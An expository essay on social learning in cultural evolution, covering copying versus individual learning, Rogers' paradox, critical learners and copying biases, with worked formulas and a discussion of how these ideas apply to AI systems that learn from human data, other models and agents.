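# Which sources an AI learner should imitate: social learning, efficiency and exploitability

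## What copying gains a learner and what it risks

Social learning means acquiring behaviour or beliefs by copying others or being taught by them. In individual learning, a learner finds out what works through its own trial, observation or reasoning. Researchers in cultural evolution, the study of how knowledge and customs change as people pass them on, have modelled the balance between the two since the 1980s. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem, because their systems learn much of what they can do from human writing, examples and judgements, and a growing share from other AI systems. Copying saves a learner the work of discovery, but the learner may also pick up whatever is wrong, out of date or planted in the material.

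A newcomer could learn which wild mushrooms are safe to eat by testing them one at a time, but one of those tests might be fatal. Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, use this example to show why copying is attractive. Someone who watches what the locals pick benefits from tests that other people have already done. They add that the locals' own behaviour has to be sound.

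They also describe a case in which copying failed. Robert Burke set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north, and after the return journey he and his two surviving companions, Wills and King, ran out of food. They had seen Aboriginal people making bread from the spores of nardoo, an aquatic fern, and began to live on it themselves. They ate what looked like enough but grew steadily weaker, because nardoo is toxic and barely digestible without the right processing. The local practice was excellent, but the explorers had copied it without the processing that made nardoo safe to eat. Burke and Wills died, and King lived because the Yantruwanta, a local people, took him in.

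Competing behaviours, beliefs or skills that a learner can copy are usually called variants. Eating nardoo after proper processing, eating it without that processing, and not eating it are three variants. A maladaptive variant leaves the learner worse off by the learner's own measure of success. Evolutionary biologists measure success by number of descendants, but most people do not. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson, in a passage that the blogger Collins reproduces in *Maladaptive ideas*, give the example of beliefs that help people become educated professionals while limiting how many children they have. Such beliefs are maladaptive by the biologists' measure, but may not be by the professional's own.

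The simplest policy is unbiased copying: the learner picks a source at random and does the same, checking neither the source nor the content. A little algebra shows when this beats testing. Call the value of the right variant b, the harm from a wrong one h, the cost of finding out for oneself c, and the proportion of sources that have the right variant p. A learner who tests, and always gets the answer, ends up with b − c. An unbiased copier can expect pb − (1 − p)h. Copying comes out ahead whenever

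c > (1 − p)(b + h).

If eating a good plant gains a learner 10 points, eating a poisonous one loses 30 and testing a plant properly uses up 8, copying is better than testing as long as fewer than one source in five is wrong. Deadlier plants make both copying and testing more dangerous, since a learner who tests alone can also be poisoned. The main difficulty is that the learner seldom knows how often sources are wrong.

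### Why cheap copying pays, and what it lets in

Boyd and Richerson worked out the consequences of this trade-off in a series of books and papers, starting from the observation that accurate information takes a lot of effort and resources to get. *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness* uses the sense of taste as an example. Many plant toxins are bitter, so spitting out bitter things is a sensible rule. But plenty of poisons are not bitter, acorns become good food after cooking or leaching, and some bitter compounds are medicines. Detailed chemical analysis would work far better, but the number of natural compounds is too large for any body to do this, and even a dog's nose needs a long muzzle and a generous blood supply. Animals instead use a rough test that takes few resources and is usually right.

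Skills are harder to judge than flavours. A kayak builder has to decide on the geometry of the frame, whether to have a keel, how to join the parts, which animal's skin to use, the animal's sex, and the time of year to kill it. With four options for each of these six decisions, there are 4⁶, or 4,096, possible boats, and building a real kayak involves many more than six decisions. A young Aleut hunter can try one or two changes and compare the boats he sees, but with small samples and noisy results he can learn little about whether his father's design is the best available. He does better to copy it and make small changes. Henrich and McElreath call this the costly information hypothesis. Learners can get accurate information with difficulty or less accurate information more easily, and when accurate information is too hard to get, they do better to use the information already contained in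 other people's behaviour.

Tinkering with a copy is also easier than inventing. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich explain in *The cultural niche* (2011) that about half of all small random changes to a reasonably good bow will improve it, whereas a large change helps only if it happens to be in the direction of a distant optimum.

Their evidence that discovery is difficult comes largely from history. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years the group had no kayaks or bows, though they remembered both. They adopted them again as soon as migrants from Baffin Island reintroduced them around 1862. Sir John Franklin's expedition starved in the 1840s in country where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The Norwegian explorer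 Roald Amundsen wintered in the same place from 1903, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and brought his crew through. The two expeditions are hard to compare because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed, and perhaps lead in his tinned food, while Amundsen had only a handful of men. The Greenland case is stronger evidence because the group's prompt adoption of the kayak shows that they still had a use for it but could not work out how to build one.

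A learner that copies because judging ideas for itself takes too much time and effort will, for the same reason, be a poor judge of what it copies. Boyd and Richerson conclude that natural selection cannot produce a mind that adopts every useful belief or practice and rejects every harmful one. To benefit from copying, a learner has to be credulous. Boyd illustrates this with two theories of illness in *Culture*, a short essay for the Leakey Foundation. A person will believe that tiny invisible organisms cause disease if all their neighbours believe it, and will blame witches if all their neighbours do. The same copying rule produces both beliefs. *Not by Genes Alone* (Richerson and Boyd, 2004) covers the benefits and harms of copying in adjacent chapters, titled "Culture is an Adaptation" and "Culture is Maladaptive".

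People often benefit from copying others on trust. Chilli peppers burn the mouth, and people who enjoy them have overcome an aversion that other primates share, but their traditional use in meat dishes probably protected eaters from food-borne disease. Pregnant women in Fiji follow taboos against eating certain marine species that carry toxins, though they give quite different explanations of why. Boyd and colleagues describe both cases, and in each a learner who relied only on her own taste or understanding would have done worse. However, *Evolutionary ethnobiology and cultural evolution* (2018) counts ineffective and unsafe traditional remedies among the maladaptive traits that copying keeps alive. It draws on an argument by Tanaka and colleagues that the treatments that spread through a population are not always the most effective.

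In laboratory experiments, children who watch an adult open a puzzle box using both necessary and pointless actions copy all of them, even the ones they could tell were useless by looking at the box. Chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless actions, so they open the box more efficiently. Their approach works because a puzzle box is simple enough to understand by inspection, but it would not be enough for learning to make something as complex as a kayak.

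Many evolutionary psychologists blame harmful behaviour on modern surroundings rather than on copying itself. They argue that human learning mechanisms evolved to pick up what was useful in the Pleistocene and misfire now because conditions are so different. Boyd and Richerson reply that general-purpose learning has to be inaccurate to keep its demands on the learner bearable, and that this was as true in the Pleistocene as it is today. The first view implies that an AI system that trained and worked in the same conditions could copy freely without much danger, but if Boyd and Richerson are right, free copying would still be risky.

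### Error, age and intent

A source can mislead a copier in three ways, and the remedies differ. A neighbour who tells a newcomer where to find edible roots, for example, may be mistaken. She may have learned about the roots in another valley, or before the local soil changed, so her advice was once right but no longer applies. Or she may deliberately send the newcomer elsewhere to keep the good patch for herself.

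Error is the easiest of these to deal with. If neighbours make mistakes independently, a learner can catch many of them by comparing several neighbours' answers. Comparison is much less useful against outdated knowledge, because the neighbours may all have learned from the same people at the same time. Boyd and colleagues describe how this happens. Imitators copy other imitators, in a chain that leads back to someone who examined the world directly. The longer the chain, the more likely it is that the world has changed since then, or that someone in the chain moved to a different place. Rogers' paradox, the result that copying can spread through a population without leaving it any better adapted, has the same cause. It helps to know when and where the person at the start of the chain made their observations.

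Intent is harder to guard against, because a source that wants a particular outcome can adapt to the learner's checks. Exploitability is how much a source can harm a learner, or steer it for the source's own benefit, by choosing what to show it. The source doesn't have to lie. If a seed merchant truthfully describes only his good harvests, a buyer who goes by the average of what she hears will still overrate the seed. In the inequality above, someone else is now setting p. A learner can be exploitable long before anyone takes advantage of it. For example, one that always follows the majority can be steered by anyone able to manufacture a majority. Harm can also occur without anyone planning it, because some behaviour spreads even though it harms the people who adopt it.

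### The five kinds of source an AI system copies

*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines social learning as any learning influenced by observing another individual or that individual's products. Because the definition includes products, it covers AI systems, most of which never observe a person.

Training text is the largest source by volume. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns by predicting the next piece of text across enormous collections of human writing, and it picks up mistakes along with facts, styles and skills.

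Demonstrations are records of someone performing a task, such as a driver steering or a programmer fixing a bug. In behaviour cloning, a developer trains a system to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation, then lets the system act on its predictions.

An AI system learns less directly from human ratings than from demonstrations. Raters judge AI outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict those judgements and can then score far more outputs than people could read. The system is trained to produce outputs that score well, so it picks up the raters' preferences without needing to see them do the task.

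An AI learner can also imitate other models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, usually to get much of a large system's ability at a lower cost.

An AI learner can also imitate other agents at run time, after training is over. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. It may read messages from other agents, or a skill file, which contains written instructions for a job and can be passed from one agent to another. Reading this text doesn't change the model itself, but the text becomes part of the model's input and changes what it does next.

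These channels differ in who can add to them. Anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a training collection. Demonstrations and ratings often come from people the developer hired, although many products also collect ratings from users. A teacher model passes on choices its developer made, perhaps at another company. The safety of a shared skill file depends on who can edit it.

### Where the comparison with people and animals breaks down

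The trade-off between how hard information is to get and how accurate it is also applies to AI, since it doesn't depend on genes. The Go-playing programs that Brinkmann and colleagues discuss are an example. AlphaGo began by reproducing moves from a large database of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and still surpassed human play. A program can play any number of games of Go and learn immediately who won, so accurate information is easy to get and copying saves little. Few tasks provide feedback like that, and nobody can test a legal argument or a diet a million times overnight.

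The history of Go also suggests that a tradition of human play can stay below the best possible level for decades. The quality of professional players' decisions barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. However, quality was measured using an open-source variant of AlphaGo Zero, so the measure may favour moves in that program's style.

Natural selection shaped human copying rules over a very long time, as people who were too gullible or too sceptical tended to leave fewer descendants. Boyd and Richerson expect selection to balance the advantages of imitation against "the risk of catching pathological superstitions". This explanation does not carry over to AI, because AI training has no such history. The developer decides which sources the system sees, how much weight each gets and what counts as success, so any balance between copying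 and caution has to come from the developer.

Unlike evolution, developers can discard a bad source before the learner copies it, train two versions on different material and compare the results, or withdraw a faulty model and start again. "Maladaptive" also means something different for an AI system, because its success is measured by a score that somebody else picked. Any harm that the score leaves out goes unrecorded, so if raters prefer confident answers, a confident falsehood counts as a success.

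Copying also works differently in people and language models. Burke's party had to choose one way of preparing nardoo, whereas a language model trained on the web learns to predict every variant it finds there, including both sound medicine and quackery. Which variant it produces depends on the question and on later training. A developer can therefore work on what the model has learned or on how it uses what it has learned, but success at one does not guarantee success at the other.

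The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith raised a broader doubt about borrowing from biology when he reviewed Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* for The New York Review of Books in November 1986. He admired the book but argued that evolutionary theory gets its explanatory power from three assumptions: mutation is not adaptive, offspring do not inherit what their parents acquired, and inheritance comes in discrete genes, equally from two parents and from no one else. None of these holds for culture, which limits what a theory of culture can rule out. They don't hold for AI training either, because engineers make changes on purpose, a student model takes over what its teacher acquired, and a single system draws on the writing of millions of people. A result from a model of animals or people is therefore a hypothesis about AI systems until someone tests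 it on them.

The resemblance is closest for agents at run time. Nobody vets each message or skill file before an agent reads it, so whether the agent copies it depends on the tendencies it acquired in training.

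## When to copy and when to find out for oneself

The inequality c > (1 − p)(b + h) treats the proportion of sources that are right as fixed. In a population where many learners copy, that proportion depends on how many of them do, because copiers only pass on what others have found. The anthropologist Rogers (1988) explored the consequences in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, using an invented species called the snerdwump. He showed that the ability to learn from others can evolve by natural selection without leaving a population better off on average, contrary to what many researchers had assumed.

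### Why copying pays less as it spreads

Snerdwumps live in an environment that changes now and then, and each is either an individual learner or a copier for life. Copiers do what a random member of the previous generation did, which saves them the effort of finding out which behaviour suits current conditions. Snerdwumps that do well leave more offspring, who learn the same way as their parents.

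An individual learner does equally well whatever others do, but a copier's success depends on how common copying is. When copiers are rare, almost everyone they could copy has studied the environment directly. Copiers then get information that is only a generation old without having to study the environment themselves, and they do better than individual learners as long as the environment changes slowly enough. If everyone copied, nobody would study the environment, and the information in circulation would get older until it was worthless. Copying therefore spreads only until copiers and individual learners do equally well, since any extra copiers would do worse. Rogers' paradox is that the population as a whole then does no better than it did before copying appeared, because copiers only match individual learners, who do as well as they always did.

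Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, extended the model to individual learners who sometimes get things wrong, and the online tutorial *Model 18* goes through the algebra. Let p now be the probability that an individual learner finds the right variant, and q the proportion of the population that has it. The right variant is worth b, a wrong one is worth nothing, and individual learning reduces the payoff by c. In each generation, the environment changes with probability u, which makes every existing variant wrong. An individual learner's expected payoff is bp − c. A copier's is bq(1 − u), since it benefits only if its source was right and the environment has stayed the same.

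If a proportion x of the population are copiers, then q settles where

q = (1 − x)p + xq(1 − u), which gives q = (1 − x)p / (1 − x(1 − u)).

Here (1 − x)p counts the individual learners who are right and xq(1 − u) counts the copiers who are. When x is close to 0, q is close to p, so a copier can expect bp(1 − u). That is more than bp − c whenever c > ubp, so copying gets a foothold if finding out costs more than a copier loses to change. When x reaches 1, q falls to 0. The two kinds of learner do equally well when

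x = (c − ubp) / (c(1 − u)).

*Model 18* uses b = 1, p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and u = 0.1, which puts the equilibrium at 83% copiers. Halving c, the amount subtracted from an individual learner's payoff, lowers this to 56%. At 83%, a copier's information comes from someone who studied the environment six generations earlier, on average. There is a 60% chance that nothing has changed since then and a 50% chance that the person was right to begin with, so a copier's expected payoff is 0.3, the same as an individual learner's (0.5 − 0.2).

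The average payoff is the same as before copying appeared, because the effort copiers save exactly makes up for the accuracy they lose. But by the same formulas, only a third of the population now has the right variant, compared with half when everyone learned alone. For anyone who cares about how much a population knows as well as its average payoff, the result is worse than the paradox suggests.

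The equilibrium is also only an average. In the simulations in *Rogers' Paradox*, a textbook chapter on the model, copiers spread while the environment is stable, then decline when it changes and leaves them all out of date at once. Populations with copiers sometimes do better than populations without them, and sometimes far worse.

Rogers calculated how slowly the world would have to change for a population to copy heavily and still keep up. The environment would have to stay the same for 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years in human terms, for nine in ten individuals in his model to be copiers and for behaviour to match the environment with a correlation of 0.9. He therefore expected people to decide for themselves which foods are worth gathering, because availability changes quickly, and to copy hunting techniques, which are hard to work out alone and slow to go out of date.

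He still took it for granted that culture had helped people settle in places where no other primate could live, but his result shows that the ease of learning by copying cannot be the whole reason. He also listed the abilities his model left out. Snerdwumps don't favour successful individuals or better behaviours when they copy, never improve what they have copied, and learn in the same way however good or bad the available information is. Most attempts to resolve the paradox add one of these abilities to the model.

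### Copying first, learning alone first, or dividing the work

Real animals can learn in both ways. Enquist and colleagues proposed critical social learning, in which the learner copies first and turns to individual learning if the copied variant proves unsatisfactory. In a population made up entirely of critical learners, the proportion with the right variant settles where

q = q(1 − u) + (1 − q(1 − u))p.

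With the numbers from *Model 18*, 91% of critical learners have the right variant and their average payoff is 0.87, compared with 0.3 for individual learners. Critical learners learn individually only when copying has failed, which happens less than a fifth of the time. Pure copiers do worse as they become more common, whereas critical learners do better, because each one that corrects a mistake becomes a good source for the next generation.

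Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats individual learning. Once critical learning is common, rival strategies can't displace it unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very fast, or copying takes much more effort than individual learning. How often individual learning succeeds makes little difference.

A conditional social learner tries individual learning first and copies only if that fails, while a critical learner does the reverse. Both strategies allow two attempts, so for given odds of success at each they are equally likely to find the right variant. Their average costs differ because the learner always makes the first attempt but makes the second only if the first fails. Suppose copying succeeds with probability k and costs d, and individual learning succeeds with probability p and costs c. The average cost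 is d + (1 − k)c for a critical learner and c + (1 − p)d for a conditional learner. Copying first costs less when k/d > p/c, so a learner should start with whichever method has the higher chance of success relative to its cost. If individual learning works half the time and costs ten times as much as copying, copying should come first as long as it works more than once in twenty attempts.

Under that rule, behaviour that is nearly right earns nothing. *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved* (Rendell, Fogarty and Laland, 2009) simulated learners who earned something for such behaviour, in an environment that also varied from place to place. Copying worked less well there, because a neighbour's solution might not suit the learner's own location. Critical learners often incurred the fitness penalties of both copying and individual learning, and conditional learners outperformed them over a much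 wider range of conditions than in a uniform environment. Copying first typically became the better choice only once the penalty for individual learning was about ten times that for copying. Where there were few ways to be wrong and individual learning was unreliable and heavily penalised, even random copying without any check beat both strategies.

*Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* (Kharratzadeh, Montrey and colleagues, 2015) suggests a solution that doesn't depend on checking. In the simulation, every agent has limited attention and faces two problems. A specialised hybrid learner solves one problem itself and copies someone else's answer to the other. Similarly, some birds forage in groups whose members look for different kinds of food and share in what the others find.

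Suppose there are two problems, each with five possible answers. An individual learner who splits its attention equally gets each problem right 60% of the time and incurs the penalty for learning twice. A specialist who gives one problem its full attention always gets it right and incurs the penalty once. If half the population specialises in each problem, and each problem changes with probability 0.2 per round, then by the model's formula a specialist who copies a random agent has a 67% chance of getting the other problem right.

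In the simulations, social learning raised average fitness most in stable environments where individual learning took a lot of effort, and the advantage grew with the number of possible answers. However, the researchers assumed that attention to one problem takes away from the other. If individual learners could study both problems fully, specialists would save effort but would no longer be more accurate.

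### When learners copy their neighbours

In Rogers' model, any agent can copy any other. Rendell and colleagues placed 6,400 agents on a grid. Each agent could copy only its eight nearest neighbours, and its offspring replaced one of them. When learning individually greatly reduced an agent's fitness, copying spread to almost the whole population and lowered average fitness below what individual learners would have achieved.

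This happened because copiers outcompeted individual learners where the two groups met. A copier living next to an individual learner gets fresh information without having to gather it, so it does better than its neighbour and its offspring take the neighbour's place. Copiers deep inside copier territory can learn only from one another and do badly after the environment changes, but they are too far from the edge to affect the competition there. If an individual learner appears among them by mutation, the surrounding copiers immediately benefit from its knowledge and outcompete it.

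Rendell and colleagues then let population size depend on how well the members were doing, and copying still spread. The population stabilised at a smaller size if poor performance slightly reduced survival, and died out if it reduced survival more.

The outcome depended on offspring staying close to their parents. When offspring could settle anywhere, Rogers' original result came back, even if agents still copied only their neighbours. This kind of grid and Rogers' perfectly mixed population are both extreme cases, and Rendell and colleagues expect real populations to fall between them. Pure copying even raised average fitness when the environment had only ten possible states and learning individually greatly reduced fitness. This also required young agents to start by copying their parents. Those parents had done well enough to reproduce, so copying them increased the number of good examples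 in the neighbourhood.

### When knowledge accumulates

So far each problem has had a single right answer, which a learner either has or lacks, but most human skills improve in stages. A rock can serve as a simple axe. Sharpening it, drilling a hole in it and fitting a handle make it a better axe, but one that is harder to copy in full. Ehn and Laland (2012), in *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, modelled skills as a series of such steps, each of which depends on the one before. A learner working alone with an 85% chance of managing each step completes between five and six steps on average.

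Rogers' paradox returned in this model. Pure copiers lost steps through copying errors and never replaced them, so a population of only copiers eventually had nothing left to copy.

Critical learning no longer solved the problem reliably. A critical learner has to decide what counts as good enough, and if it accepts a basic version, it stops there. As such learners become more common, fewer of them do any work of their own, and the advanced versions disappear because nobody rediscovers them. In one example, once learners who settled for a single step had taken over the population, they were worse off than individual learners. Each learner did best by aiming for three steps, but the population did best if everyone aimed for six. The extra work was not worth it for the learner who did it, and those who later copied the result got the benefit.

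The best strategy also depends on how much each further improvement is worth. If every step is worth as much as the last, there is no sensible point to stop, so it is best to copy and then always try to improve the result. Ehn and Laland call learners who do this "individual refiners", and in their model these learners also accumulated far more knowledge over the generations than any others. If each step is worth less than the one before, critical learning with a demanding standard usually does best. Conditional learners solve Rogers' paradox in both cases, but they don't build on what earlier generations knew, because they try to learn on their own first and copy only if they fail.

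*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Eriksson, Miu and colleagues, 2024) describes a more recent computer tournament in which competing programs decided when to learn something new and when to improve what they already knew. Refined behaviours brought greater rewards as the population converged on a few successful ones, and under these conditions blind copying and extreme credulity did well. This is compatible with Ehn and Laland's result, because blind copying works only while somebody is refining the behaviours. After many rounds of improvement, a newcomer is unlikely to find anything better alone, so checking adds little.

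### How good the check has to be

Critical and conditional learning both assume that learners can tell when they have the wrong variant. A person who eats a bad mushroom may find out within hours, but someone who copies a poor investment strategy or an ineffective remedy may never know. The value of copying therefore depends on how often learners misjudge whether their variant is right.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 agents in an environment that changes with probability u = 0.01 at each time step. Individual learning succeeds with probability 0.66, which a 5% penalty reduces to p = 0.627. Adapted agents, meaning those with the right variant, survive each step with probability s = 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the rest, and newcomers replace those that die. If everyone learns alone, the proportion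 adapted is 0.93 × 0.627, or about 0.58. It is still about 0.58 when agents can also copy one another without penalty, as Rogers would have predicted.

The following calculation uses these numbers but does not come from their paper. Suppose every agent copies a random member of the population and then checks the result. Let e be the chance that it keeps a bad variant after checking it. If it spots the problem, it tries to find the right variant alone. The proportion adapted, q, then settles where

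q = s[(1 − u)q + (1 − (1 − u)q)(1 − e)p].

The term (1 − u)q is the chance that a learner copies a variant that is still right. Otherwise the learner copies a bad one, and recovers only if the check detects it (probability 1 − e) and the learner then succeeds in learning alone (probability p).

| Chance of keeping a bad variant (e) | Proportion adapted (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.85 |
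| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0 |

The benefit of copying depends on how well learners can check what they copy. With perfect checking, copying raises the proportion adapted from 0.58 to 0.89. If learners miss about 81% of bad variants, they do no better than if they had all learned alone, and if they miss 90%, they do considerably worse.

A check that catches only one bad variant in five is enough to break even because the environment changes so rarely. Good variants last a long time, while bad ones face a new check each time someone copies them. If the environment changes faster, the check has to be better. To break even, learners must catch about a third of bad variants if u is 0.1 and about three quarters if u is 0.5. Learners who are good at finding things out for themselves also need a better check, because they give up more by copying. With p =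 0.9 and the original rate of change, they must catch nearly half.

These figures are optimistic because they rest on three assumptions: checking uses no resources, a check never rejects a good variant, and each check has an independent chance of catching a mistake. The third assumption fails when a bad variant looks right to everyone, because the tenth check is then no more likely to catch it than the first.

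### Adding an AI that learns from everyone

Collins and colleagues simulated what happens when people can also learn from an AI system that has learned from people. The simulated people can learn alone, copy a random person or consult the AI. Consulting the AI carries no penalty. At the end of each time step, the AI takes on the average of the whole population, so it is right as often as people are.

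The model is extremely abstract. It contains one AI system and one right behaviour at a time, and the AI learns from an accurate average of everyone, whereas real training data represent some groups far better than others. The AI can't explain its answers, and it doesn't affect how fast the world changes. Collins and colleagues say that such models should help people think about the problem and that readers should interpret them cautiously.

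Adding the AI left the proportion adapted at about 0.58. Making it harder or less reliable to copy other people, which made the AI relatively more attractive, had no long-term effect either. An AI that reflects the average of the population is no more likely to be right than a randomly chosen person, so asking it is another low-effort way of copying.

The researchers then made the AI unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone. People used it much less, but the proportion adapted did not rise, because those who were blocked went back to individual learning, which only brings the proportion to 0.58.

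Letting people override the AI after seeing its answer raised the proportion of the population that was adapted at all three rates of change that Collins and colleagues tested, though by less when the world changed very quickly. These critical learners ask the AI first and work the problem out themselves if its answer turns out to be wrong. With 58% of the population adapted, a person has about a 58% chance of getting the right variant by relying on the AI alone, a 63% chance by learning alone, and an 84% chance if they can try both.

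They connect this with Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people overseeing certain AI systems be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. In the simulation, people always know when the AI has failed. The calculation above suggests that a right to override would achieve much less for people who seldom notice a bad answer.

Choosing a source in advance can still help when the sources differ. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) showed that choosing carefully among agents, whether people or AI systems, is worthwhile only if they differ in performance or cost. Their method estimates how often each agent is right on each type of task and updates these estimates as results come in. They report that the method resolves a variant of Rogers' paradox by narrowing down which learning strategies are worth trying.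 They also found that people chose poorly when picking from a set of assistants themselves, and did better when the method chose for them.

Collins and colleagues also varied how often the AI learned from the population, this time assuming that people could override it. Beyond a certain frequency, extra updates made almost no difference, so a developer could save money by updating less often. Updating too rarely lowered the proportion adapted, and lowered it more the faster the world changed.

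An AI can also learn for itself, for example by running code to see whether it works or by playing games against itself. When the simulated AI could do this with little effort and usually succeeded, the proportion adapted rose substantially, whether or not people checked its answers, because the AI added its own discoveries to what people already knew. When it learned with little effort but often reached the wrong conclusion, it made the population worse off unless people were already overriding bad answers. It replaced what it had learned from people with its own mistakes and passed these on to everyone who asked.

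In the last set of simulations, each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of learning successfully on their own fell by a tenth, so five uses would reduce a 63% chance to 37%. Even with overriding, the proportion adapted fell below the level that critical learners reached without this loss of skill. When people could also learn from one another, which carried a larger penalty but no loss of skill, they gradually shifted away from the AI and the proportion adapted stayed high. A population that had already settled at the lower level recovered after the researchers phased the AI out. Loss of skill is especially harmful to critical learners because they have only their own ability to fall back on when the AI is wrong.

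## Whom to copy: rules studied in people and animals

Critical social learners copy first and check afterwards, but learners can also make fewer mistakes to begin with by choosing their sources well. Since the 1980s, researchers have documented at least 26 rules for when and whom to copy (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025, *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*). A rule is worth using if it raises the chance of copying the right variant, compared with unbiased copying, by enough to justify the extra effort.

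Some copying rules take more effort than others. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012), in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, give the example of making an arrow, which takes time and practice to learn. A learner who follows the majority has to study the techniques of three or more people in detail, while one who copies the most successful person can compare results first and then study a single technique.

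### Copying the successful and the prestigious

Payoff bias means copying whoever gets the best results, so the learner has to be able to see those results. *Cognitive culture* (Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011), a review of research on copying rules, reports that sticklebacks, a type of small fish, are more likely to copy another fish that is doing better than they are. But results often come too late to be useful. A farmer deciding whether to plant potatoes like everyone else will not find out for months whether another crop would have done better.

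Payoff bias beats unbiased copying when results depend mainly on the variant, but fails when they depend mainly on luck. Suppose one way of growing grain yields an average of one sack more than another, but weather and soil make each farmer's harvest vary independently with a standard deviation of five sacks. If two farmers use different methods, the one with the better method has the bigger harvest only 56% of the time. Comparing their averages over ten harvests raises this to 67%.

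Prestige bias means copying the people whom others watch, consult or defer to. The learner only has to see how other people treat a source, so the rule still works when results are hidden or slow to appear. It works better than unbiased copying as long as the people who confer prestige can recognise skill. Fijian women who avoid eating toxic species during pregnancy first learn the taboos from their families, and later seek out respected local people to refine that knowledge.

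Prestige tends to spread beyond the skill that earned it. *Social Learning Strategies* (Kendal, Boogert and colleagues, 2018) reports that Fijian villagers trust a successful yam grower's advice about medicinal plants. Learners may also copy a high-status person's haircut or diet, whether or not it contributed to that person's status. If people defer to whoever others already defer to, someone who becomes popular early can stay popular after the original reason is gone.

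### Copying the similar, the old and the up to date

What works for a successful person may not work for the learner. Copying similar people helps if a visible marker, such as dialect or occupation, is correlated with the circumstances that determine what works. Suppose half the farmers in a district work wet land and half work dry land, each needs its own seed, and 80% of farmers have the right seed for their land. A newcomer who copies a random farmer gets the right seed 40% of the time. If dialect correctly indicates a farmer's type of land 90% of the time, copying someone with the same dialect raises this to 72%.

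The same marker is less useful to a minority. If only one farmer in ten works dry land, half of those who sound like dry-land farmers work wet land. A dry-land newcomer who copies someone with the right dialect then gets the right seed 40% of the time, which is still much better than the 8% from random copying. Payoff bias could do worse than either if wet land produces the biggest harvests, because the newcomer would copy farmers whose seed doesn't suit dry land.

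People can use similarity well to guide their copying when the signal of it is clear. *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* describes an experiment in which a perfectly reliable signal showed participants how similar their situation was to that of the people they could copy. Participants fully adjusted their use of social information in response, though real signals are rarely so reliable.

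Age is also easy to see, but whether it helps depends on how fast the world changes. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, modelled two opposing effects. People with harmful habits tend to die earlier, so those who reach old age are more likely to have good ones. On the other hand, the longer ago people learned something, the more likely it is to be out of date. In a population of roughly constant size, older people are more likely than younger ones to have the right variant if

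p < 1 − u / (1 − s₀/s₁).

Here p is the proportion of young learners who acquire the right variant, u is the chance that the environment changes in each period, and s₁ and s₀ are the chances of surviving a period with the right variant and with a wrong one. If the survival chances are 93% and 85% and the chance of change is 1%, older people are better sources unless more than 88% of young learners acquire the right variant. That threshold falls to 42% if the chance of change is 5%, and older people are never better sources if it is 10%.

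A strong preference for copying the old seldom evolved in Deffner and McElreath's simulations. In conditions that should have favoured it, nearly everyone already had the right variant, so it hardly mattered whom anyone copied. The preference became common only when copying sometimes failed. A preference for copying the young evolved when the environment changed often, but not so often that most learners did better learning on their own. Many skills take years of practice, which is another reason to copy older people, but the model leaves it out. But Kendal and colleagues report that children learning a skill prefer to copy an adult even when another child seems to know more about the task.

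Someone's age is only a rough guide to how current their information is. A learner that knows when each observation was made, and roughly how fast things change, can favour recent information directly. This ability helped decide the best-known contest between copying rules.

### The social learning strategies tournament

*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell et al., 2010) reports on a competition that offered €10,000 for the best strategy for learning in a changing world and drew 104 entries. Each entry was a set of instructions for agents in a simulated population of 100. The agents had 100 possible behaviours, most worth little and a few worth a lot.

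In every round, each agent chose one of three moves:

- Innovate gave the agent accurate information about the payoff of a randomly chosen behaviour that it did not yet know.
- Observe showed it a behaviour that another agent was performing, with an imprecise estimate of the payoff.
- Exploit meant performing a behaviour it already knew, which was the only way to earn anything.

Each move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Agents lived for 50 rounds on average. Those with higher average earnings were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring usually inherited their strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last quarter of each simulation. Every strategy first played every other in pairs, and then the ten best competed together under a wide range of conditions. In the first stage, every behaviour had a 1% chance per round of changing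 its payoff, and in 5% of observations the agent learned a different behaviour from the one it had watched.

The best strategies relied on Observe for almost all their learning. Neither the organisers nor their committee of experts had expected this. Good strategies also spent little time learning, because agents earned nothing while learning, and did most of it just after payoffs had dropped.

The winner was discountmachine, which Daniel Cownden and Timothy Lillicrap had entered. It estimated the current value of a behaviour as

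w(1 − p)ⁱ + m(1 − (1 − p)ⁱ),

where w is the payoff when the agent last had information about it, i is the number of rounds since then, p is the estimated chance of change per round and m is the estimated average payoff of all behaviours. The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that nothing has changed. If a behaviour was worth 20 ten rounds ago and the average is 5, its estimated value is 18.6 when p is 0.01 but only 10.2 when p is 0.1.

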